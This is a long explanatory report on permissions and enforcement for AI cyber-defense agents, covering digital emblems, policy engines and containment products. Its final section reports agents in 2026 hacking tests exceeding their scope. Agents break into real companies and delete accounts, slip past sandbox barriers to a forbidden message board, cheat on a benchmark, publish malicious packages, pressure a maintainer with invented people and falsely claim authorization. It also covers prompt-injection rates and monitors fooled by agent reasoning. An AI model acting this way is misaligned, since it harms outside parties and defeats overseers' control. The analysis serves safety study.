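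In Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, Philippe Stoll of the ICRC explains that the emblem is meant to stop attackers from claiming they didn't know a target was protected. It can't block an attack. The emblem matters more as attacks become automated, because a program that attacks thousands of machines could check each one for it.

### How a check would work

*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft of requirements for an internet standard, gives the most detailed public account of how an attacker would check for an emblem. The attacker would choose a target, look up whether its domain name has an emblem, and then confirm that the emblem is authentic and belongs to that target.

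Attackers must be able to check for an emblem without being detected. If a hospital could see who was checking its emblem, it would be warned of the attack, and so would anyone who put an emblem on a military server as an alarm. Attackers would then stop checking. A hospital must also be able to remove its emblem without leaving a trace, because an emblem may sometimes make an attack more likely. For example, a criminal might use a list of working hospitals to find victims who will pay quickly.

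These requirements make it harder to prove a violation. The draft describes three levels of proof: that an attacker could have found the emblem, that the attacker retrieved it, and that the attacker also verified it. Because lookups must be undetectable, the hospital can prove only the first, which may be enough to answer an attacker who claims not to have known. But if the hospital later removes the emblem and all trace of it, it may struggle to prove even that the emblem was there to find.

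Tying emblems to domain names leaves gaps too. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that some protected systems may not have a domain name, and a heart monitor on a private network probably wouldn't. An attack on a network address can also affect every website that uses it, as the football blocks in Spain did, so an attacker would have to know and check every domain name at that address to be sure that none had an emblem.

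### Forged and misused emblems

A signature makes an emblem hard to forge, but attackers can steal the secret key used to sign it. The draft therefore requires a way to deal with stolen keys, such as canceling them or making them expire quickly.

An army could also put a genuine emblem on a server that isn't entitled to one. A state, another party to the conflict or some other body competent under international law would authorize the emblem's use, so the attacker may have to trust a signature that its enemy authorized. The signature can prove that the health ministry approved the emblem, but not that the server does only medical work. Painted red crosses have the same weakness, though drone footage can sometimes show soldiers carrying ammunition into a marked building. An attacker would find it harder to tell what a server is doing without breaking into it.

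It is a mistake to treat every unmarked server as a permitted target, because hospitals have legal protection with or without the emblem, which only makes that protection visible. Normally, far fewer systems will be marked than are protected, especially in the emblem's first years. A program that checks only for emblems would treat the server of a small clinic that never applied for one like any other machine.

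### The state of the standards work

The idea of a digital emblem has wide formal support. In 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes governments, adopted a resolution by consensus encouraging further work on it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, has adopted a pledge on the emblem, according to the ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026).

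The technical standard is taking longer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, is responsible for it. Ermert reports in *DIEM* that the IETF postponed the work at its Dublin meeting because participants disagreed about how many kinds of organization should benefit. The IETF approved a working group in May 2025 and told it to finish the requirements first, then an overall architecture, and then the protocol for finding and checking emblems.

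*Digital Emblems (diem)*, the IETF group's public history, gives 30 November 2025 as the deadline for last-call comments on the requirements. The group was still revising the requirements in July 2026, and the draft now lists uses as varied as diplomatic pouches and protected wetlands. The wider scope may attract more supporters, but it also gives the group more needs to reconcile.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, began two related projects in December 2025. ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* describes one of them, a technical report due in January 2028 with support from the ICRC, Saudi Arabia, Microsoft and Broadcom. The report will recommend how the agency should take part, so it won't oblige anyone to check for emblems. The emblem prototype still needs tests under real conditions, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Cruz Vermelha cria "emblema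 digital" para ampliar proteção humanitária ao ciberespaço*.

Both attackers and defenders could use the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues include network operators and technical systems among those who might check it. Suppose an intruder is using a hospital's server to relay an attack, and a cyber-defense agent at another organization is about to block the server. If the agent found a valid emblem, it would know that patients may depend on the connection.

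Bellovin and colleagues ask what software should do when its intelligence identifies a machine as a valid target but a tag marks it as protected. Under the law on physical hospitals, a hospital that one side uses to harm its enemy loses its protection only after a warning, normally with a reasonable time to comply. This suggests that a program that finds a valid protective tag on its target should stop and refer the decision to a person, who can issue the warning and judge the response.

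## Writing and enforcing a complete permission for a cyber-defense agent

A cyber-defense agent can act on the right kind of machine, on its own network and within its permitted hours, and still do serious harm. In an example from *SecODD* (2026), an agent detects a critical server renaming large numbers of files, which is typical of ransomware. It cuts the server off from the network, ends its users' sessions and freezes an account that programs use. But the renaming was part of an approved migration, and the agent has disrupted a service that customers rely on.

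*SecODD* borrows an idea from self-driving cars called the "operational design domain", which is a written statement of the conditions a system can handle. The agent's statement didn't mention the migration. *SecODD* recommends reducing an agent's authority when it has no information about planned changes, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before the agent contains anything. The owner should also suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical machine.

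These remedies make a mistake less likely, but other limits determine how much damage one does. An air defense battery can fire or hold fire, while an agent can do anything from blocking one address to wiping a disk. The agent's permission therefore also has to cover the kind of action, whether anyone can undo it, how often the agent may repeat it, and which other systems depend on the target.

### Actions, reversibility and rate

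If an agent isolates an infected laptop from the network, an analyst can reconnect it quickly. If it disables the user's account, the user also loses access to every other machine. If it wipes the disk, any file without a backup is lost.

Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. Reconnecting the server in the migration example may take one command, but somebody then has to work out which files had already moved. A permission should therefore limit how long each action may last, even when the agent can undo it.

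An action that is harmless on most machines can be destructive on a few. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test network where the defending software could at first remove user accounts. The automated attacker mostly took over root, the account with full control of a machine, and removing root broke the machine, so the researchers dropped the action. They had also wrongly assumed that defensive actions always succeed. An agent that doesn't check its results may report that it has stopped an attacker who is still active.

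Software can also repeat a mistake very quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. No agent decided to crash them, but an agent that mistook a routine update for malware could isolate every laptop that installed it. A cap of five hosts in ten minutes would limit it to five before a person had a chance to look.

The cap also slows the agent when the infections it detects are real. An infection that doubles every two minutes spreads from one machine to 32 in ten minutes, and the agent may isolate only five of them. Alarms on dozens of machines at once could mean a fast attack or a mass false alarm, so a person should decide which it is.

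The cap's effect also depends on how the software counts. If the count resets on the hour, the agent can isolate five hosts at 9:59 and five more at 10:00. A rolling count, which covers the ten minutes before each new action, prevents this as long as it carries over when the owner renews the permission.

### Damage that follows dependencies

The harm from an exploding shell falls with distance. The shell's fragments spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so, ignoring air resistance, roughly one twenty-fifth as many hit a person at 100 m as at 20 m. A no-fire area with a fixed radius can therefore protect a hospital.

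Distance gives no such protection on a network. Cutting off a license server in Lisbon may stop a design office in Oslo and leave the machine in the next rack unaffected. Let $D(x)$ be the set of systems that stop working properly when $x$ goes offline, including $x$ itself and anything that relies on it indirectly. If the protected list $N$ names a patient-record server but not the storage server it depends on, an agent can disable the first by isolating the second. To prevent this, the permission has to require

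$$D(x)\cap N=\varnothing$$

which means that taking $x$ offline would not disable anything on the protected list.

Spare equipment complicates this test. Suppose a company has two servers that translate names into network addresses. Isolating either one does no harm because the other takes over, but isolating both stops almost everything. The agent therefore has to test the target together with the set $S$ of machines that are already offline:

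$$D(S\cup\{x\})\cap N=\varnothing$$

The result is only as good as the map of dependencies. If the map randomly omits 5% of the links, a server with 20 direct dependents has a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of having at least one dependent missing from the map. Software can find many links by monitoring network traffic, but a week of traffic may not include a job that runs once a month.

### One permission in full

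Suppose a hospital gives its agent this permission (the details are invented):

| Limit | Terms |
|---|---|
| Hosts | The 1,200 machines in the inventory group "office workstations" |
| Time | A 30-minute lease from 09:00, which the analyst on duty can renew |
| Evidence | Confirmed compromise: two independent detections on the host within five minutes |
| Actions | Isolate the host, block an outside address at the hospital's firewall, or disable a user account, each for up to 60 minutes |
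| Protected | Domain controllers, patient-record servers and anything they depend on |
| Rate | No more than five hosts in any ten minutes |
| Anything else | Refer to the analyst and take no action |

In the notation of the bounded grant, the agent may take action $a$ on host $x$ at time $t$ only if

$$x\in Z \;\wedge\; t_0\le t\le t_1 \;\wedge\; a\in A \;\wedge\; I(x,t) \;\wedge\; D(S\cup\{x\})\cap N=\varnothing \;\wedge\; n(t)<5$$

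where $A$ is the set of three actions, $I$ is the evidence test and $n(t)$ is the number of hosts the agent has acted on in the previous ten minutes.

The lease limits when the agent may start an action. If it isolates a laptop at 09:29, the laptop can stay isolated until 10:29, so something other than the agent has to release it. If no analyst has looked at the laptop by then, it may come back online still infected.

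An agent that loses its link to the analyst has to stop when the lease ends, at most half an hour later, just as a cut-off battery has to stop firing when its permission expires. A longer lease would let the agent keep working without the link, but it would also leave a faulty agent active for longer.

The evidence test is the hardest part to write. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an investigating agent on 475 real incidents and 319 false alarms. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real incidents but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms, a rate within the range the paper gives for experienced human analysts. It rejected only 61% of the false alarms about password guessing.

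In that test 60% of the cases were real, far more than most security teams see. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites one operations center where true attacks caused 0.01% of alerts. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real. At the *SIR-Bench* rates, the agent would confirm 97 real attacks and about 2,600 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its confirmations would be correct. Requiring a second check with the same error rates would raise this to about 12%, if the two checks' errors were independent. For 99% of its confirmations to be correct, the agent could wrongly confirm only one of the 9,900 harmless alerts.

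*OpenSec* (2026) found a similar weakness in four leading language models, each of which acted as an incident responder in 40 simulated episodes. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they showed too little restraint. The paper measures, among other things, how often a model fetches trusted evidence about a target before containing it. A permission could require the agent to fetch such evidence first, and a separate program could check that it had.

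### The permission applied to three machines

At 09:12 two detectors report malicious activity on an office laptop, which is contacting a cloud server that the attacker has rented. At 09:14 two detectors report that the attacker has also reached a domain controller, a server that checks logins across a Windows network.

| | Laptop | Domain controller | Attacker's cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the host group? | Yes | No | No |
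| Compromise confirmed? | Yes | Yes | The test doesn't fit |
| Protected? | No | Yes | No |
| Within the cap? | Yes | Yes | The cap counts hosts, not addresses |
| Result | Isolate it | Refused; refer to the analyst | Cannot decide; refer to the analyst |

The agent isolates the laptop. It can't decide whether to disable the user's account, because the evidence test covers only hosts. Malware on a laptop doesn't prove that the attacker has the user's password. The hospital could add a test for accounts, such as a login from a second country while the user is at work.

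The permission clearly forbids action against the domain controller. But Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. The agent therefore has to wait when delay can do serious damage. Isolating the server could lock the whole hospital out of its computers, though, so allowing a smaller action against it would be better than adding it to the host group.

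The permission fails in a different way with the rented server. The agent can't isolate a machine it doesn't control, but it could block the server's address at the hospital's firewall. "Confirmed compromise" makes no sense as a test here, because nobody broke into the server. Without a cap on how many addresses it can block, the agent could block thousands in a minute.

A better clause might let the agent block an address if a confirmed infected laptop has just contacted it and no other machine in the hospital has used it in the past month. The block would affect only the hospital's own users, so the hospital can judge most of the likely harm from its records, but it can't tell from them whether a doctor will need another website at that address tomorrow.

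### Commands, playbooks and credentials

The hospital also has to get these terms into its firewall, login system and laptop software, which may come from different companies. OpenC2 is a common language for such commands, published by the standards body OASIS. A command has an action, a target and optional arguments, and may name the device that should carry it out. This one isolates a laptop for 60 minutes, in milliseconds:

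```
{
  "action": "contain",
  "target": {"device": {"device_id": "laptop-0417"}},
  "args": {"duration": 3600000}
}
```

The arguments can include a start time, a stop time and a duration, but all three are optional in *openc2 0.2.0*, the Docs.rs documentation of a code library for the language. Under the first version of the standard, a command that omits them takes effect immediately and never expires. The hospital's software should therefore reject any containment command without an end time.

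OpenC2 leaves the decision to act to other software. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) calls such a language "necessary but insufficient" for coordinated responses and excludes sensing, analysis and the choice of action from its scope.

A second OASIS standard, CACAO, covers the order of steps. It is a format for playbooks that software can run, where a playbook is a procedure for handling a particular kind of incident. The current version is *CACAO Security Playbooks v2.0* (2023). A playbook can branch on a condition, send an OpenC2 command or hand a step to a person. The hospital's playbook might isolate the laptop if there are two detections and otherwise call the analyst. But an agent with an administrator's password could ignore the playbook.

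An expiring credential is harder to ignore, because the firewall refuses commands without a valid one. Some credentials also carry conditions. In macaroons, a design that Google researchers published in 2014, the issuer starts with a secret key $k$ and an identifier, then adds each condition $c_i$ to a chain:

$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(k,\text{id}), \qquad s_i=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1},c_i)$$

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The conditions might be "before 09:30" and "only block addresses". The agent receives the conditions and the last value in the chain. It can add another condition, for example before passing the credential to a helper program, but it can't remove one because it doesn't have the earlier values. The firewall has $k$, so it can recompute the chain and check every condition.

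A credential like this can't enforce the cap of five hosts because it doesn't record what the agent has already done, so something else has to keep count. If the firewall and the laptop software keep separate counts, each may allow the agent five actions.

### Checks outside the model

Many newer agents use a language model, which acts by making tool calls. Each call names a tool and its arguments, such as "isolate" and "laptop-0417". A policy engine is a separate program that checks each call against written rules before the tool runs.

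Writing the rules into the model's instructions isn't enough. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models explicit lists of the tools they were allowed to use, and the models didn't reliably follow them. The researchers then put a program between the models and the tools. It checked signed credentials, hid forbidden tools and refused calls to them, and unauthorized calls fell to 0%. This protection fails if an attacker steals the key used to sign the credentials, or if the agent delegates work to another agent with broader permissions.

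Attackers can influence a defending model because it reads text they write, including e-mails, file names and log entries. An instruction hidden in such text is called a prompt injection. Most tests of policy engines measure how often an injection leads to a harmful action.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests its engine on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and on ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) tests a system called Omega against five kinds of attack.

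| Source | Test | Attack success without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| *NOMOS*, Gemma model | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% | 0% |
| *NOMOS*, Gemma model | AgentDojo Slack | 70.5% | 0% |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | Privilege escalation | 99.5% | 0% |

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task develops. A mathematical solver checks whether each change would allow any new tool call. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any change that adds a permission needs approval.

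The main tests approved every addition automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates didn't depend on the approval step. They came largely from the rules that the language model wrote. When a person reviewed the rules and removed unsuitable ones, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

A hospital could instead use Progent's fixed rules, which apply to every task and which no later rule can loosen. A person would write the permission once, and the language model could only narrow it.

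The effect of enforcement on task success varies. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with the engine as without it. An agent under attack chose the right tool more often with Omega's rules active, because the refusals let it correct its plan. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking forbidden changes can raise task success, since a forbidden change may ruin the task without causing an error. But this works only where the system's state is enough to show that a call breaks the policy; an engine can check that two detections exist, for example, but not that they are correct.

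*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that policy engines reduce task success mainly when their policies are incomplete and block legitimate actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) blocks calls to any tool whose effects it can't model, such as general shell commands, and such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped on one benchmark. Task success could fall further for a cyber-defense agent than results from banking and office tasks suggest, because investigators use shell commands constantly.

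Engines also can't stop an attacker who gets the agent to misuse an action the policy allows. In the *NOMOS* banking tests, the attacker's instructions diverted payments to payees the user already had. Someone attacking the hospital could plant false evidence on five healthy laptops, let the agent use up its allowance on them, and then attack a sixth.

After that, every case goes to the analyst, who may start approving requests without reading them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found that human approval helps only if an automatic check has already filtered the requests, and that reviewers become less effective when they receive too many. It recommends a fixed approval budget, which limits how much an attacker can gain by flooding the analyst with requests.

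### Automatic containment in commercial products

Microsoft's attack disruption is one of the best documented automatic containment systems on sale. It combines signals from devices, accounts and e-mail, and acts without human approval when it detects an attack with enough confidence. In May 2026 Microsoft added device isolation as a preview. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, each isolation covers a single incident and ends automatically, although an operator can release the device sooner. The feature covers end-user workstations, much as the host group in the hospital's permission does.

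Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where the system isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first detection. It spent 102 seconds reaching a decision and 26 seconds carrying it out. The attacker's program had downloaded more malicious code before that detection, so the attacker had more than 128 seconds. Microsoft says the system isolates a device only at a confidence level where it is right 99% of the time, but the post gives no data to support this.

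An older action, "contain", makes the other protected computers refuse connections with a suspect device. If the device changes its address, they block the new one and unblock the old one, but Microsoft says this can take up to five minutes. During that time, they may accept connections from the suspect device and block another device that has been given its old address.

For domain controllers and other critical servers, Microsoft uses the kind of smaller action that the hospital's permission lacked. AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, a Microsoft blog post, explains that the software limits only the network functions that attackers use and keeps essential ones running. DorFenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, adds that these servers have less routine activity, so the system gives weaker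 signals on them more weight. Acting on weaker evidence makes sense if the action is small enough, but a mistake could still interrupt logins for a whole company.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how customers can exclude user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic action, but advises against doing so. Customers must open a support case to turn the whole system off.

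Some settings limit automated responses less than their names suggest. A device group on the "Semi" level requires approval for some repairs, but Microsoft says that attack disruption can still act on it without approval. Only "No automated response" excludes the group. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that the account exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by a customer's own detection rules, so a sensitive account on the exclusion list may still be disabled. Other automation can also undo a response, for example by re-enabling every current employee's account, including one that attack disruption has just disabled.

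Attackers can also use exclusions to hide. *The Exclusion Ratchet* studied exceptions that security teams add to detection rules to reduce false alarms. An attacker could freely satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file's path, for example by giving a file the right name. Another 33% required the privilege to write to a protected folder. A protected list should therefore identify machines by digital certificate and give each entry an expiry date.

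Neither of Microsoft's configuration pages describes a cap on how many devices the system may isolate in a given time, though the product may have an internal limit. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes an automation that lets the customer set how long an isolation lasts and whether an administrator must approve it.

Independent laboratories test products of this kind. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention & Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) used 50 scenarios modeled on skilled attackers. Such scenarios can show how often a product stops an intrusion, but a tester also needs plenty of harmless activity, such as file migrations, to measure how often the product isolates a healthy machine.

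*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured both in a simulation, using a language model's verdicts on two days of data with 73 attack cases. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the software automatically contained entities at 80% confidence or more, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell from 76 a day to 6, but it contained only 17 cases. Two of its 16 actions a day were wrongful. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this to 1.3 of 14 actions a day.

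The automatic policy missed attacks partly because it could close alerts that the model classified as harmless. A permission therefore also has to control whether an agent can close alerts. The hospital's agent has no authority to do so, which means staff would see more of these attacks but would also have more alerts to review.

### CAGE Challenge 4

Some researchers want cyber-defense agents to learn their responses by trial and error. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no such agent in production use. Researchers usually compare these agents in simulations, especially CAGE Challenge 4.

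The simulated network consists of a headquarters, a contractor network and two deployed networks of two zones each. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes five defending agents, one for each zone in the deployed networks and one for the headquarters. The attacker starts in the contractor network and always keeps a foothold there. It can also get in elsewhere when a simulated user opens a phishing e-mail.

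According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), each exercise has a planning phase followed by two missions. The phase determines which zones can communicate. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) adds that each mission prioritizes the work of a different deployed network. A permission for such a network would also have to change with the phase, since cutting off a zone may be tolerable during planning but very damaging during the mission that prioritizes its network.

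The simulation deducts points for harmful actions but doesn't forbid them. The team loses points when users can't work or reach services and when the attacker does damage. It also loses one point each time it orders a Restore, which reinstalls a host from a clean image and takes five steps. A defender can therefore restore any number of hosts if it expects the benefit to outweigh the lost points.

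Rice and colleagues reran the two defenders with public code, using 100 episodes of about 500 steps. KEEP averaged -191 points and H-MARL Expert -131 (higher is better), both close to their published scores. KEEP ordered about 77 Restores per episode, and only 45.6% of them were correct by its own criterion. In a paired comparison, points deducted for Restores accounted for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so H-MARL's lead came mostly from ordering fewer Restores.

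The scores also depend heavily on the attacker. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against an attacker that concentrated on causing damage. A hospital couldn't infer from the usual score how either defender would perform against an attacker that behaved differently.

Rice and colleagues also tested whether a supervisor could direct the agents. The simulator silently discards an order if the agent is still carrying out its last action. Their scripted supervisor could see exactly where the attacker was, but only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP's agents and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL's took effect. When it waited until an agent was free, about 99% took effect. Against the more damaging attacker, this improved the scores by 173 and 316 points.

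A person trying to restrain a real agent could have the same problem if the screen shows only that a command was sent. OpenC2 lets the sender ask for a reply when the command is complete, and the hospital's software could alert the analyst if no reply arrives.

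## Whether AI agents keep to the scope they are given

A hospital can tell its agent exactly which machines it is allowed to touch, but the agent might still touch others. In 2026, developers and testers published several cases of AI agents exceeding their scope, nearly all from cybersecurity tests in which the agents had orders to attack. In a typical test, known as capture the flag, an agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Testers usually switch off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public version, to see what the model could do without them.

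*Incident Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such test that the institute ran. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations during tests, and it added a fourth incident in a longer analysis in September. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers an attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) separately describes a test by Irregular, which evaluates the hacking skills of OpenAI's models.

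*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also gives an outside account of the Hugging Face attack, based on six days of work at OpenAI for the research group METR. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used a message board they weren't supposed to have.

| Test | Limit | Did anything enforce it? | Known crossings |
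|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Attack only the simulated networks; no rules on using the internet | No; the internet was open, though a sandbox walled off AISI's other systems | 10 of 122 runs |
| Anthropic, four incidents | "No internet access", but no list of permitted systems | No; a misconfiguration left the internet open | 7 runs |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | "No internet access" | No; a misconfiguration left the internet open | At least one real website |
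| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No internet access and no contact between agents | Yes, but the agents got past the barriers | About 1,200 agents on the message board |

Anthropic's seven runs can't be turned into a rate. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model might have reached the internet, but some of those agents may have had no working connection and so could not have gone outside their scope.

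### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was using seven models to compare two simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but it set no rules on what else they could do online.

The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

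These rates are less reliable than they appear, because the runs affected each other. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. An agent also left messages and accounts in public, and later agents used them. Sol's run reused a credential that another company's agent had left behind, so Sol might have behaved better if AISI had tested it alone.

Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But some agents left their scope even with correct instructions, so the error explains only part of the behavior.

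### Limits that the testers drew badly

As with the shootdowns, the remedy depends on whether the limit was wrong, the agent misjudged the target, or the agent ignored a limit it knew about.

None of Anthropic's four prompts listed the systems the agent could attack. Anthropic told the agent only that it had no internet access. An agent that believes this has some reason to treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise. When a misconfiguration gave the agent internet access, the zone $Z$ in effect became everything online. A list of permitted addresses would still have limited the zone despite the misconfiguration.

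An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also had no way to stop, because a fault in the test software kept its command to end the task from working. It broke its own target by accident and tried eight times in all to end the task. It then broke into an outside party's machine, and it never questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission. This incident worries Anthropic less than the other three, largely because the model tried to quit.

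Giving an agent a workable way out of a task can make a large difference to whether it stays in scope. In another of the incidents, an internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. When Anthropic replayed the run with an instruction that the model could report a broken task and end it without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. The hospital's agent has a similar way out because it is instructed to refer anything its permission doesn't cover to the analyst, but this works only if the analyst answers or the agent can stop without an answer.

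### Targets that looked as if they were in scope

In Irregular's test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation.

In a similar coincidence, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network. The model downloaded user data and deleted at least one account. When researchers paused replays of the run to ask about the company, the model said in 75% of its answers that it was authorized. When they then asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that nobody had.

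The same mistake about the same company occurred in four separate runs of the test, much as two Patriot batteries both mistook a Navy jet for a missile. Having three copies of an agent vote on whether a server is in scope may not help much if all three rely on the server's name.

The internal research model attacked machines near its lost target because it mistook them for other competitors' targets. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, which was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further stretch of ten actions, it would still have a 57% chance of continuing past 100 actions ($0.945^{10}$). If whatever kept it going in one stretch persisted into the next, it might never stop.

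### Limits that agents knew about and crossed

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was unauthorized and took part anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and then treated the message as permission. In military terms, the agent that posted "GO" had no engagement authority to delegate. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

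The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

Difficulty is probably only part of the cause, because agents also worked longer on these tasks and so had more time to find the board. Many of the agents already had the answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

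The incident involving Mythos 5 is harder to classify. The model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which would make this a case of mistaken targeting. Anthropic gave a similar account in July, when it called the incidents closer to operational failures.

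In September it changed its view. Its researchers showed the outputs from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it was on the public internet.

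The model may not have knowingly lied about the simulation. But an investigator can't tell from an agent's explanation whether it mistook its target or disregarded a limit, because the agent's goal of finishing the task may have shaped the explanation. A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent's actions change.

### Instructions and barriers

Anthropic also tested how long an instruction stays effective. Its researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and added a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did.

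These replays began with a model already well into an attack, so an agent starting fresh might do better. But the result suggests that an agent given a permission at 09:00 may not keep to it until it expires at 09:30. A policy engine has an advantage because it checks every action against the same rule.

The content of the instruction matters too. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%), which makes sense because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and almost all of the remaining activity was read-only. A forceful prohibition in the instructions reduced the rate to zero.

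Barriers have their own weaknesses. In the tests by Anthropic and Irregular, the barrier was missing and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. OpenAI had barriers in place and had tested them, but the agents found previously unknown flaws. The sandbox around AISI's own systems held, but no agent tried to break out of it, and agents had little reason to try because they already had internet access.

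None of these cases compares the same agents on the same task with and without a barrier, so they can't show how much enforcement adds. They do show that a barrier needs someone to watch it. AISI's general security monitoring caught its agents on 28 July, three days after the activity began. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know what it meant. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the attack, but Hugging Face had already disclosed it by then.

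Automatic monitors might have been faster. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well the monitor works.

Anthropic's replays are less reassuring. One of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An outside check is weaker if it relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing, just as a headquarters' approval of a shot is weaker if it relies on the battery's own mistaken label.

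### Two tests that rank the same models differently

In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, in a fully simulated environment with the cyber classifiers off. AISI counted how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) that nobody had asked for and whose targets were out of scope. Astra did this kind of activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Because the environment was simulated, the instructions were probably the only limit on what the model did.

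By contrast, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says in its safety report on Astra that the model is better at staying within its authorized scope.

Both results may be correct. The tests used different tasks, and OpenAI's training may have removed one kind of overreach while leaving another. But if two scope tests rank two models' safety differently, neither test gives a general rate for either model. The strength of a 0% score as evidence also depends on the number of runs. No crossings in 100 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

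### What the developers changed

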